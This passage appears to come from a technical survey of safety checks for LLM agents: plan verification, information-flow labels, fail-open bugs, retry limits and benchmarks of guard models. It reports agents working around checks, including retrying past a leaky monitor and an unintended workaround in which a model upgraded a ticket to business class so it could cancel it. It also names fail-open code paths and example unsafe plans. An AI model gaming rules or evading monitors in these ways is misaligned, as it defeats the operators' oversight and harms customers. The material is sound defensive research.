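4. Stopping before the first step is better than stopping halfway. This matters only when an earlier step does something that a later block can't undo. Reading a list changes nothing.

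An action check with access to the trajectory could also catch the leak, and it may be the better check for this task because it could examine the real address and text.

Girrens and Wang offer a way to meet the third premise without knowing any run-time values. They label each piece of data with C, its confidentiality, and I, its integrity, meaning how far the operator trusts its source. With levels that run from low to high, data may flow from a source s to a destination d only if:

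C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(d) ≤ I(s)

Data may go to a destination only if the destination is cleared for data that sensitive and the source is as trustworthy as the destination requires. A value made from several inputs takes the highest confidentiality level and the lowest integrity level among them.

Suppose the company labels the customer list confidential and allows the email tool to receive only public data. The plan with `body=customers` fails because confidential is higher than public. An email with the fixed text "The report is ready" passes, even in a plan that also reads the list. The check also rejects a less obvious leak, where the agent emails "yes" only if a certain name is on the list, because the decision to send depends on confidential data. But it rejects the harmless original plan too, because `total` inherits the label of the list it came from. The company could clear the email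 tool for confidential data, but then the check would also allow the plan with `body=customers`.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and banking, turning on this strict check cut the share of tasks completed from 53 to 29 percent. The check rejected the plan in about 53 percent of runs, mostly because the plan fed data from an untrusted source into a sensitive action. Many legitimate tasks require this, such as paying the amount on an invoice.

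The security gain was small in comparison. Planted instructions succeeded in 0.4 percent of attack runs without the check and in none with it. Keeping tool results away from the planner had apparently already stopped most of these attacks. An attack that altered an account number without trying to change the plan would be a better test of the labels.

### When to switch the check on

Designers often leave the plan check optional because it adds cost and delay, and because plans change. A rule-based filter adds almost no cost or delay, but an LLM judge adds another model call before the agent can start, and a strict information-flow check can reject half the work. If the agent changes its plan after the first lookup, the wrapper has to run the check again. In *Osprey* (2025), a framework for agents in safety-critical control systems, the agent always writes a complete plan, and a short command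 turns approval on or off. With approval on, the user can accept, edit or reject individual steps.

The plan check is most useful when a plan contains an action the agent can't undo and when the executor must follow the plan. It adds little to a task with a single tool call, since the action check will inspect the same call with its actual arguments. It also adds little when every tool only reads data and the results stay with a user who is allowed to see them. An operator could automate the choice by rating each tool's impact, as *KAIJU* does, and running the plan check only when a plan includes writing or deleting.

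If the checker is a language model, Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving it a different prompt from the planner's or using a different model, so that it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes.

### Tying execution to the approved plan

An approval covers only the version of the plan that the checker saw. Suppose the wrapper approves the plan to email Dana a total, but the counting tool fails. The agent might then change the plan and email her the customer list to count herself. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) proposes that the system never edit a validated plan while it runs, and that it create a new version for any change to the plan's structure.

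The check on the new version of the plan should cover the completed steps as well as the remaining ones. The only step left may be `send_email(to="Dana", body=customers)`, and a checker can't evaluate it without a record of where `customers` came from.

Circumstances can also change while the plan stays the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, which ties each approval to one revision of the plan, the current state of the task and a single execution. If an application approves paying an invoice and the company then blocklists the vendor, the approval lapses. Because each approval works only once, a retry after a lost response can't use it to pay the invoice again.

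EffectMatch also compares the changes an operation makes with the changes the application approved. It commits the operation only if it can establish that the set of observed changes is complete and exactly matches the approved set. Suppose the application approves marking an invoice as paid, but a hidden rule in the database also creates a notification. The notification was not approved, so the system reverses both changes. No check on the plan could have found the notification, because it was not in the plan.

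In tests on twelve business tasks, EffectMatch accepted every clean run and rejected the result in all 39 combinations of a task and a deliberately introduced fault. The researchers wrote the specifications behind the approvals by hand, which would be a lot of work for an agent with varied tasks. The method also works best with databases that can hold a change before making it final. Once an email has gone out, the system can only stop the steps that depend on it.

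Forcing an agent to follow its plan can improve its performance too. Oota and colleagues replaced the general-purpose executor with several specialised ones, each of which enforced a particular planning structure. Success rose from 48 to 92 percent on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, and from 36 to 44 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs. The ALFWorld gain may not carry over to real tools, because the best executor there ran several candidate plans and kept the best result. An airline's agent can't compare plans this way if running each one cancels a real booking.

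Approving a plan can also affect how closely the system checks the steps that follow. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), accepting a plan in that coding agent moves the session into another permission mode. One option is an automatic mode in which a classifier helps decide what the agent may do. Users may not realize that by approving a plan they are also choosing how closely the agent will be supervised.

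### Failing closed, failing open and retrying

Any of these checks can fail. *PolicyGuard* (2026) is a filter that looks for confidential data in prompts to coding agents. It fails closed, blocking the prompt if the classifier takes longer than ten seconds, replies in the wrong format or gives an unrecognised verdict, or if the service returns an error. It does this because a leak is irreversible, whereas a mistaken block only inconveniences the developer.

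Suppose a check times out at random on 1 percent of 100,000 plans, and one plan in a thousand is unsafe (invented figures). Of the 1,000 plans that time out, about one is unsafe. Failing closed, which means blocking all 1,000, is worthwhile if the unsafe plan would do more harm than blocking the 999 acceptable ones. That is likely for bank transfers and unlikely for seat-map lookups. If an attacker can cause timeouts, for example by making the agent produce an enormous plan, a larger share of the timed-out plans will be unsafe, which strengthens the case for failing closed.

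Blocking every action can be dangerous when a machine is already moving. When its main check is down, *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a wrapper for robots, blocks ordinary actions but still allows a few emergency actions that the operator authorised in advance, such as stopping or asking a person for help.

Developers often build checks that fail open, possibly without intending to. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular open-source agent systems and found 146 places, in 30 of the systems, where the code failed open on a bad model reply. STORM, a research assistant, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and requests the answer "Yes." or "No." It rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" counts as approval.

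Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional check that uses a model to judge whether a tool call complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the code returns "allow". Two later safeguards would block the call if the checker reported an error, but they receive an ordinary approval. Most of the 146 gaps are less serious. Weng and colleagues judged 23 exploitable, and fixing the gap itself would have hindered the attack in only one of those cases. However, their security analysis left out features that are off by default, as optional checks often are.

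Retry limits matter because an unsafe plan may pass on a later attempt. If a check misses 10 percent of unsafe plans and its errors are independent, an agent that submits eight unsafe versions has a 57 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of getting at least one through. Real errors are not independent, so the risk can be lower or higher than this. A rule-based filter lowers it by rejecting the same plan every time, but detailed feedback may raise it by leading the agent to unsafe plans that the filter misses.

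Girrens and Wang allow no retries and give the planner no feedback, so one badly formatted plan ends the task. Chow and colleagues allow repairs when a program fails, but the model that rewrites it receives only the existing code and a restricted error report, with no content from the website. When retries run out, He and colleagues run the partly verified plan, which is reasonable only if its actions are still checked before the tools run.

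## Proving that a plan obeys written rules

Pattern filters and LLM judges can both miss a fault in a plan. A program verifier can prove mathematically that no path through the plan breaks a given rule. It requires the plan in a formal language and each rule as a specification, meaning a rule written precisely enough for a program to test a plan or trajectory against it. Proof can also cover some rules that an action check can't enforce.

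### Rules that a monitor can enforce

An action check is a kind of execution monitor. It watches a program's steps and intervenes when the next one would break a policy. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if its only power is to stop the program. Write P(σ) for "execution σ is acceptable". The policy must meet three conditions:

1. P judges each execution by itself. The monitor observes only what the program actually does, so the policy can't depend on what the program might have done instead.
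2. ¬P(τ) ⇒ ¬P(τσ) for every continuation σ. If a partial execution τ is unacceptable, no later step can make it acceptable.
3. ¬P(σ) ⇒ ¬P(σ[..i]) for some i. An unacceptable execution is already unacceptable after some finite number of steps, i.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties, and each rules out some bad event. Schneider's example is "never send a message after reading a file". The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. After a read, the monitor stops the program at the first attempt to send.

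"After writing a file, read it back" is a different kind of rule. Right after the write, the trajectory breaks the rule, but reading the file would fix that, so the second condition fails. A monitor that stopped the agent whenever the rule was unmet would block every write, while a monitor that allowed the write couldn't make the agent read the file afterward.

An operator can substitute a stricter rule that forbids the agent, after writing a file, from making any other call until it has read the file back. Schneider makes the same substitution for a seller who has taken a customer's payment. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't force the seller to act. Likewise, an agent can finish right after the write without reading the file. A monitor that could insert its own calls could read the file itself, but that goes beyond stopping a program.

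The theorem does not apply to tools that analyse a program before it runs, because they have information about all its possible executions. A plan gives a verifier the same kind of information. The verifier can find a path that writes a file and never reads it, and reject the plan before the write happens.

### Writing a policy as formulas

Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, uses two kinds of specification. A tool contract covers a single call. It has a precondition on the inputs, for example that a payment is positive, and a postcondition on the output, for example that the tool returns a confirmation number. A policy specification is a logical formula about the whole trajectory. The airline's rule about flown tickets becomes:

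∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true

For every call c that cancels a reservation, there must be an earlier call c′ that checked the same reservation and confirmed that nobody had flown on it. The symbol ≺ means "happens before", and rid is the reservation number. Formulas can also trace where a value came from. One requires a refund amount to derive from a reservation the agent has looked up, which rules out an invented figure.

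A language model drafts the contracts and formulas from the policy document and tool descriptions. The researchers compared the drafts with the policy clause by clause, corrected them and added missing rules by hand. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. Soteria reuses each domain's formulas for every task in that domain.

For each request, the agent writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan consists of states, and each transition between states can make one tool call. A guard, a true-or-false condition on the data collected so far, determines which transition comes next. Every path ends in either an accepting state, where the task is complete, or a halting state, where the agent can't safely continue.

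### How the verifier rejects the airline plan

The faulty plan for cancelling RES123 has four working states:

1. LOOKUP gets the reservation and goes to CHECK_AGE.
2. CHECK_AGE computes `hrs`, the hours since booking, and goes to CHECK_RULES.
3. CHECK_RULES goes to DO_CANCEL if `hrs` is 24 or less, and otherwise halts at NOT_PERMITTED.
4. DO_CANCEL cancels the reservation and ends at DONE.

Soteria translates the plan into conditions for the Dafny verifier. For each state s, Soteria keeps a formula Σ(s) that describes everything known about the plan's variables when the plan reaches s. At CHECK_RULES, for example, Σ contains the postconditions of the two earlier calls. Dafny then checks three properties.

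First, every call must satisfy its tool's contract. If the plan calls a tool with precondition P and arguments v under guard g, Dafny must prove that Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(v). At DO_CANCEL, what the plan has established so far must imply the cancellation tool's precondition.

The second property, progress, requires that the plan can reach every state and that at least one guard holds at each state, which means Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ. The faulty plan passes because `hrs` is always at most 24 or more than 24. If the second guard were "more than 30", a booking made 27 hours ago would leave the plan stuck.

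The third property is compliance with the policy, which the plan violates. For each tool that a rule mentions, the verifier keeps an imaginary log of calls with their step numbers, arguments and results. At the end of every path, it requires each entry in the cancellation log to have a matching entry in the flown-status log, with a lower step number, the same reservation and the result "true". On the path to DONE, the cancellation log has one entry and the flown-status log has none, so Dafny reports an error and Soteria reports the broken rule to the planner. The path to NOT_PERMITTED satisfies the rule because it contains no cancellation.

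The planner can repair the plan by adding a flown-status check before DO_CANCEL. The formula requires both the call and an answer of "true", so a plan that made the check but cancelled regardless of the answer would fail again.

The read-back rule works the same way with the order reversed. Each write needs a matching read with a higher step number, and a plan fails if it can finish without that read.

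These proofs assume that tools behave as their contracts describe, that any value a language model supplies partway through meets its stated condition, and that the plan can't loop back to an earlier state. Soteria checks each tool's result against its contract and aborts on a mismatch, but by then the tool has already acted.

### From a proved plan to the agent's actions

A proof about a plan applies to the agent only if the agent follows the plan. Soteria has a strict mode that blocks every call the plan doesn't allow at that point. This can be too rigid. If the plan expects a cancellation but the customer also asks the agent to look up RES456, strict mode blocks the harmless lookup.

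In its more flexible mode, Soteria gives the agent the plan as a flowchart of remaining steps and lets the agent choose its own calls. The action check must then catch any violation. It adds the proposed call to the trajectory so far and evaluates the relevant formulas. This needs no theorem prover, so it takes far less time than a call to a language model.

Schneider's limit also applies to the action check, which can test the flown-status rule before each cancellation but can test the read-back rule only when the task ends. If an agent stops following its plan after writing a file, the check detects the missing read too late to block the write. The tests of Soteria provide little evidence about this case because only two of its 98 policy formulas require a later action.

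### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail customer-service tasks, in which a language model played the customer, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tool calls. They compared it with no wrapper, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails set up as an LLM judge of each call, and two rule-based monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts.

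Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. Soteria reached 100 percent conformance with all four models on all three benchmarks, while no alternative exceeded 93 percent on any benchmark. The table gives the safe success rate, in percent, for Soteria and for the best alternative with each model.

| Model | Airline, best alternative | Airline, Soteria | Retail, best alternative | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon, best alternative | Toolathlon, Soteria |
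|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

Soteria made conversational tasks more expensive because it wrote a new plan after each customer message. With Claude Opus 4.6, the average cost rose from $0.32 without a wrapper to $0.80 for an airline task, and from $0.37 to $0.64 for a retail task. Soteria was cheaper on Toolathlon, where each task starts from a single request and needs only one plan. A task there cost $0.43 instead of $0.97, which He and colleagues attribute to fewer wasted steps.

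The table reports one attempt per task, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The researchers repeated the airline test with GPT-5.4-mini, running each system five times and allowing Soteria three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria's safe success rate averaged 50.8 percent, against 48.0 percent for AgentSpec, and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlapped. Soteria's lead over the agent with no wrapper, which averaged 35.2 percent, was much clearer.

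### How much the plan check contributed

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks. All figures are percentages.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini, conformance | GPT-5.4-mini, safe success | Gemini 3 Flash, conformance | Gemini 3 Flash, safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 74 | 44 | 54 | 32 |
| Plus plan verification | 80 | 46 | 56 | 32 |
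| Plus reusable sub-plans | 80 | 50 | 58 | 38 |
| Plus the action check | 100 | 60 | 100 | 62 |

Plan verification raised the number of conforming tasks by three for GPT-5.4-mini and by one for Gemini. Gains this small could be due to chance, since the unguarded GPT-5.4-mini agent's conformance rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. The action check raised the number of conforming tasks by 10 for GPT-5.4-mini and by 21 for Gemini.

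Soteria verifies procedures such as cancelling or refunding once, then treats each as a single tool, called a sub-plan. With sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini produced a plan that passed verification in 65 of 68 attempts to plan a turn of the conversation, compared with 38 of 60 without them. It still broke a rule in a fifth of its tasks when the action check was off. An agent that follows a verified plan can't break the rules, so most of these violations probably came not from the verifier but from agents departing from sound plans, as the agents that Oota and colleagues tested often did.

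The experiment did not test the action check with an unverified plan, so it does not show how much the proof adds once an action check is in place. Some of Soteria's success comes from having a plan at all. In one retail task, Claude Opus 4.6 without a wrapper made 11 lookups and identified the right customer, order and product, but then handed the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. With a plan that named the next step, it completed the exchange.

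### What 100 percent conformance measures

Soteria's conformance score counts violations of the same formulas that its action check enforces, so a monitor that evaluates those formulas correctly will score close to 100 percent even if the formulas are poor. Of the alternatives it was compared with, the LLM judge worked from the policy text, and AgentSpec used a translation of the formulas into its own rule format. Their lower scores may therefore partly reflect differences between versions of the rules.

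He and colleagues also corrected wrongly encoded specifications and added missing ones while they audited the results. An airline would be right to do the same, but in an experiment it means they partly fitted the rules to the test tasks. They report no test on new tasks.

Some of the published formulas are weaker than the rules they encode. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in either case, so a family of four on a delayed flight could receive $400 instead of $200 without violating it. Another rule forbids destructive terminal commands by searching for strings such as `rm -rf`, so it would miss the equivalent `rm -r -f`. The published versions abbreviate some details, so the running code may be stricter.

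An agent can also satisfy a formula while defeating its purpose. The airline lets customers cancel business-class tickets at any time. In one unguarded run, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, which He and colleagues call an unintended workaround. Their formulas would have blocked that run because the agent never checked whether anyone had flown. But an agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and confirmed that nobody had flown would satisfy both published formulas on cancellation.

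A second study shows how much the number of violations found depends on which rules are checked. Earlier researchers had written an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records, hand-coded 23 of the rules, and reported no unsafe runs when those 23 were enforced. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) used language models to translate more of the policy into Cedar, a language for access rules, and replayed the same 300 runs. The larger rule set blocked 167 of them, or 55.7 percent.

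The new rules may have blocked over half the runs because they are too strict for the agent to do its job, not because those runs were dangerous. They blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record. Replaying old runs can't show whether the rules are too strict, because the agent can't respond to a block and try again.

On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of 43 tasks (30.2 percent) without a wrapper, counting those where it broke rules. With Soteria it completed 8 (18.6 percent). Only 5 of the 13 unguarded completions followed every rule, so Soteria still led in tasks completed safely. How much that matters depends on which rules the other 8 unguarded completions broke. Many Toolathlon rules describe good practice, such as listing a folder before writing to it, and an agent that skips this step may still produce the correct file and harm nothing.

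Claude Haiku 4.5 also completed fewer Toolathlon tasks with Soteria, while GPT-5.4-mini completed the same number and Gemini 3 Flash slightly more. On the airline and retail tasks, all four models completed more with Soteria than without a wrapper, even ignoring violations.

### Translating rules into specifications

Neither a proof nor an action check can correct a formula that misstates the rule. Schneider described this problem for conventional programs in 2000. To enforce "never send a message after reading a file", someone has to identify every operation that sends a message, including any deep in the system.

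Language models can draft formulas quickly, but a grammatically correct formula can still mean the wrong thing. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and call specification the field's bottleneck. Their main evidence is that only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations into a planning language kept the original meaning on one benchmark.

Those figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave models a written description of a planning problem, such as how a robot should stack blocks, and asked them to write it in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning. A program then tested whether the result was equivalent to a reference version, allowing for different names and for facts that a description can leave unstated. GPT-4o's output was valid PDDL in 96.1 percent of cases, and 94.4 percent of its problems had a solution, but only 24.8 percent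 were equivalent to the reference. The best fine-tuned model, Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2 percent.

This is weak evidence about safety rules. The benchmark covers three toy domains and models that are now old, and it tests descriptions of a starting position and a goal, not prohibitions. Many of the errors also came from one narrow mistake, in which the models declared types for the objects although the domain they were given had none.

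Later results depend heavily on the task. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) let GPT-4.1 mini revise its translations in response to error reports. On problems from the same benchmark, 26.7 percent of the final translations were equivalent to the reference when the prompt had no worked example, and 41.7 percent when it had one. On a second benchmark, the figures were 84.2 and 71.4 percent respectively. The verdicts of a language-model critic meant to catch changes of meaning matched the researchers' judgement in only 13 of 24 cases.

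Temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, is closer to what a wrapper needs. Dantas and colleagues report that 44.4 to 86.11 percent of translations into temporal logic were correct, depending on how the system resolved ambiguous wording.

The newest models may do much better. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) studied translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its own agent produced valid Lean 87.2 percent of the time and a faithful translation 57.7 percent of the time. For two more recent models, an LLM judge rejected 54 translations, but a review classified only 4 of these as real translation errors. Mathematical statements are usually more precise than company policies, so this progress may not fully carry over to rules about refunds.

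Some checks on a translation can be automated. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests coverage, which requires at least one formal rule for each relevant requirement in the original text. Mondl and colleagues use Cedar's tools to find syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and an LLM judge to compare the rules with the text. The formula for airline compensation would probably pass all these tests except the judge's, because it is valid, has an effect and corresponds to a clause in the policy.

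A better way to find such a mistake is to run the formula on trajectories with known verdicts, including some it should reject. A trajectory in which the agent pays $400 to four passengers on a delayed flight would expose the error. Schneider recommended testing formal policies on scenarios this way, deriving their logical consequences, and building prototypes.

The choice of formal language also limits which rules can be translated. Cedar has no record of earlier calls, so it can't by itself require an agent to check flown status before cancelling. Mondl and colleagues leave rules about the order of actions to future work.

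### How reliable the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues also graded the evidence for nine main claims in the field. They adapted GRADE, a system from medical research. Each claim starts at High and drops one level for each of these problems found in its evidence: flaws in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. Seven of the nine claims ended at Very Low, meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

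The seven include the translation figures of 24.8 to 34.2 percent, the claim that monitors achieve full conformance in closed domains, and the "verifier tax", a finding that agents can fail to complete tasks safely even when a wrapper blocks most of their unsafe actions. The other two claims, which reached Moderate, are that no agent scored above 60 percent on a large safety benchmark and that models write grammatically valid temporal logic more than 90 percent of the time.

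Soteria is not among the 38 studies. Under the same criteria, its results would drop at least two levels, to Low or below, because they come from a single study and the tasks were simulated.

The review advises operators to prefer run-time monitoring for agents that plan as they go, arguing that nobody can verify a plan before it exists. Soteria weakens that argument by verifying a new plan for each request. But its airline experiment still supports the advice, because the action check prevented far more violations than the proof did.

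Only one person selected the review's studies. When three of the authors later screened a fresh set of search results, they agreed on 11 relevant papers that the review had missed. They also judged three of the included papers out of scope, because those papers translate ordinary language into temporal logic without involving an agent. The figures of 44.4 to 86.11 percent come from one of those three. The review's ratings may also be generous, because GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low. Dantas and colleagues suggest that readers who prefer this stricter rule should lower every rating by one level.

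## Tests on labelled plans and actions

A program verifier can prove that a plan obeys a formula, but nobody can prove that a language model judges plans correctly, so researchers test language-model checks on a fixed set of plans or actions. Each item has a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the researchers count how often the check's answer differs from the label. No tool runs, so testing thousands of items takes few resources, and researchers can run several checks on the same items.

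### Where the labels come from

A wrong label makes a correct verdict count as an error, so the scores are reliable only if the labels are accurate. People can label recorded actions by hand, but unsafe ones are rare and seldom public. Most researchers therefore have language models write unsafe examples, and label each example according to the instructions they gave the model. If they told the model to add a data leak to a plan, they label the plan "data leak". The model may not have added a real leak, or may have added an absurd one, so people or software must filter the results.

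*AgentDoG* (2026) covers many kinds of risk by combining entries from three lists: where the risk comes from, how the agent fails, and what harm results. For each example, its generator draws one entry from each list, then writes a task and tool calls to fit the combination. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) instead uses 74 open models to generate its data, which should make it harder for a check to learn patterns specific to one model. Neither method shows how often each risk occurs in real use.

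### Injecting risks into harmless plans

The most detailed test of a plan check comes from Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*. They built Safiron, the plan-checking model mentioned earlier, along with AuraGen, which writes its training data, and Pre-Exec Bench, which tests it. AuraGen works in three steps:

1. Write a harmless plan. A language model receives a description of the environment and its tools, then writes a user's request and a plan that fulfils it.
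2. Inject a risk. A model rewrites the plan to contain one of eight kinds of risk, such as a privacy violation or a financial loss, using one of four kinds of edit.
3. Filter the result. Another model scores it from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including whether the new steps fit the rest of the plan and whether the risk matches its label. A small classifier uses the scores to keep or discard the example.

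The table applies the four edits to the earlier plan, which reads the list of May's customers, counts them and emails Dana the total. The examples are invented.

| Edit | Effect on the plan | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | Changes one action | Email Dana the whole list |
| Several steps | Replaces a run of consecutive actions | Collect every customer's bank details in a file before the email |
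| New branch | Abandons the task and ends in harm | Read the list, then delete the customer database |
| Bridged branch | Takes a harmful detour but keeps the last step | Read the list, copy it to an outside server, then email Dana the total |

The bridged branch is meant to be the hardest to detect, since Dana still gets the email that the user asked for.

Huang and colleagues built Safiron by fine-tuning Ministral-8B, a small open model, on AuraGen's examples and then training it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The model received 1 point for passing a harmless plan, 1 for catching a risky plan and naming the right kind of risk, 0.5 for catching it but naming the wrong kind, and 0 otherwise. The mix of examples mattered more than the number. Changing the mix from three harmless plans per risky one to four risky plans per harmless one raised detection by 15 to 20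 percentage points, whereas increasing the number of examples from 2,000 to 10,000 often added only 2 to 5.

Eight open models wrote and edited the benchmark's plans. Three computer science students reviewed each pair of harmless and risky plans, and only pairs that all three approved stayed in. Removing near-duplicates left 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans.

### Safiron's scores on plans

All figures in the table are percentages. The false positive rates are calculated from the published scores.

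| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Right kind of risk, when caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 94.9 | 97.3 | 6.7 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5 | 42.5 | 99.0 | 95 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.8 | 97.8 | 92 | 41.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3 | 79.3 | 49 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.2 | 60.2 | 31 | 24.7 |

Huang and colleagues call the recall column "harmful detection precision", but their definition matches recall. Safiron classified about 1,587 of the 1,672 plans correctly (94.9 percent), including about 653 of the 671 risky ones (97.3 percent). It therefore classified about 934 of the 1,001 harmless plans correctly and wrongly flagged about 67, a false positive rate of about 6.7 percent.

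GPT-5 caught slightly more of the risky plans than Safiron did, but only by flagging nearly every plan. A check that passed every plan would have been 59.9 percent accurate. The scoring may exaggerate GPT-5's caution, because it counts a plan as passed only if the reply contains the sentence "There are no risks in these actions." A reply that mentions a remote risk instead counts as flagging the plan. Safiron learned during training when to use that sentence.

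Safiron is much better at detecting risks than at classifying them. It detected and correctly classified about 63 percent of the risky plans. If the wrapper returns the wrong reason to the agent, the agent may try to fix a privacy problem and leave a financial one in place.

The benchmark also resembles the training data. Both use the same four edits and eight kinds of risk, and Mixtral-8x22B, which generated the training data, was one of the benchmark's eight models. Huang and colleagues say they kept the benchmark out of all training, but they trained their most successful filter for training data on the reviewers' decisions about which benchmark plans to keep. The filter therefore selects training examples that resemble the test, even if Safiron never trained on a test plan.

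A smaller test used more independent data. For each of two multi-agent systems, it included 50 harmless plans and 50 harmful ones, which two people made by editing harmless plans. Safiron's accuracy was above 90 percent when a second model first converted the plans into a standard format. AuraGen had written the harmless plans, so only the harmful ones were a new kind of data.

In *StepGuard* (2026), Zheng, Li and colleagues later tested Safiron on other benchmarks and measured much lower average accuracy, 56.4 percent on completed trajectories and 65.3 percent on single actions. Safiron was built to check plans, so these scores don't refute its results on plans, but an operator shouldn't expect 94.9 percent accuracy when using it to check actions.

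### Judging one action at a time

StepGuard is a small model that inspects each tool call, together with the request and the trajectory so far. Its developers wanted it to learn when a call is unsafe rather than which tools look dangerous, so their data generator writes four related trajectories for each scenario. In the first, the agent takes an unsafe action at a chosen step. The second and third match the first up to that step, but then the agent refuses in the second, and in the third it notices the risk and finds a safe way to continue. The fourth uses the same tools for a harmless task.

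One language model, GLM-5.1, planned the trajectories, played the agent and its tools, labelled the steps and scored the results for quality. In one batch, only 1,630 of 5,250 groups passed the filters. Strict filtering removes many bad examples, but errors that the model doesn't recognise can pass every stage. The TrustAgent tests have the same weakness because GPT-4 filled several roles in them.

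After fine-tuning, StepGuard caught 91.1 percent of unsafe items but passed only 69.3 percent of safe ones. To correct this bias toward judging items unsafe, Zheng and colleagues used a form of reinforcement learning that gives more weight to whichever class the model currently judges less accurately. The final version passed more safe items (78.4 percent) but caught fewer unsafe ones (86.4 percent).

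StepGuard's accuracy on single actions averaged 84.8 percent across two test sets, compared with 81.3 percent for GPT-5.4. It scored 95.7 percent on actions from AgentDojo, where the danger comes from planted instructions, but 73.8 percent on actions from AgentHarm, where users openly ask for harmful things. Llama Guard 3, an ordinary content filter, scored 82.2 percent on the AgentHarm set. Adding 1,000 examples of harmful intent to StepGuard's training data raised its accuracy on that set by 8.3 points, so the weakness came at least partly from gaps in the data.

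A test on 100 human-checked trajectories from an NVIDIA dataset gave similar results. StepGuard caught 88 percent of the unsafe ones and passed 76 percent of the safe ones.

Zheng and colleagues also read all 575 of StepGuard's errors on five benchmarks and assigned each a main cause.

| False positives (307) | Count | False negatives (268) | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 134 | Missed malicious intent | 53 |
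| Suspicious material that the agent handled safely | 79 | Misunderstood or malicious tool | 47 |
| Poor workflow mistaken for a safety risk | 64 | Breach of authorisation or privacy | 47 |
| Authorised external action | 10 | Risk that builds over several steps | 47 |
| Broad but authorised scope | 5 | Planted instructions that depend on context | 44 |
| Other | 15 | Harmful misinformation or content | 18 |
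| | | Other | 12 |

Harmless uses of sensitive tools caused 44 percent of the false positives, even though a quarter of each training group was meant to prevent this mistake. An agent that handles payments all day is therefore likely to trigger false alarms at an above-average rate. The false negatives have no comparable main cause, so no single improvement would remove most of them. In one, an agent submitted academic work under another person's identity, and StepGuard passed the action after finding no planted instructions, data leak or damage to a system.

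These counts combine tests on single actions with tests on whole trajectories, so they can't give an error rate for either.

### Allowed, unrelated or unsafe

A wrapper that also enforces scope needs more than two labels. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) uses three for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. An allowed action is an appropriate next step in the user's task. An unrelated action doesn't advance the task but creates no material risk. An unsafe action could cause a consequential side effect that the task doesn't require. If the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, deleting those entries is allowed, opening a calculator is unrelated, and deleting the whole browsing history is unsafe.

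Human annotators labelled 324 actions, using only what the check would receive: the user's instruction, a screenshot with a text description of the screen, and the proposed action. Some actions came from ordinary runs. For others, the researchers interrupted a run and had a second model propose a step towards a different task. The rest came from runs where the researchers kept the original instruction but added a hazard to the computer, such as unrelated entries in the browsing history.

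Gemini 3 Pro Preview assigned the right label to 79.9 percent of the actions, GPT-5.1 to 63.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 60.2 percent. These scores understate how well the models would work as a wrapper, because a wrapper blocks both unrelated and unsafe actions, so confusing the two matters little. Gemini's published scores for the "allowed" label imply that it would have let through about 10 percent of the actions it should have blocked and blocked about 4 percent of those it should have allowed.

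Gemini correctly labelled every action from the ordinary runs, but only half of the 58 actions from the runs with added hazards. Labelling all 58 "allowed" would have scored 53 percent. With so few actions, Gemini's accuracy on the hazard runs is uncertain by about 13 points either way, but the drop from the ordinary runs is far larger.

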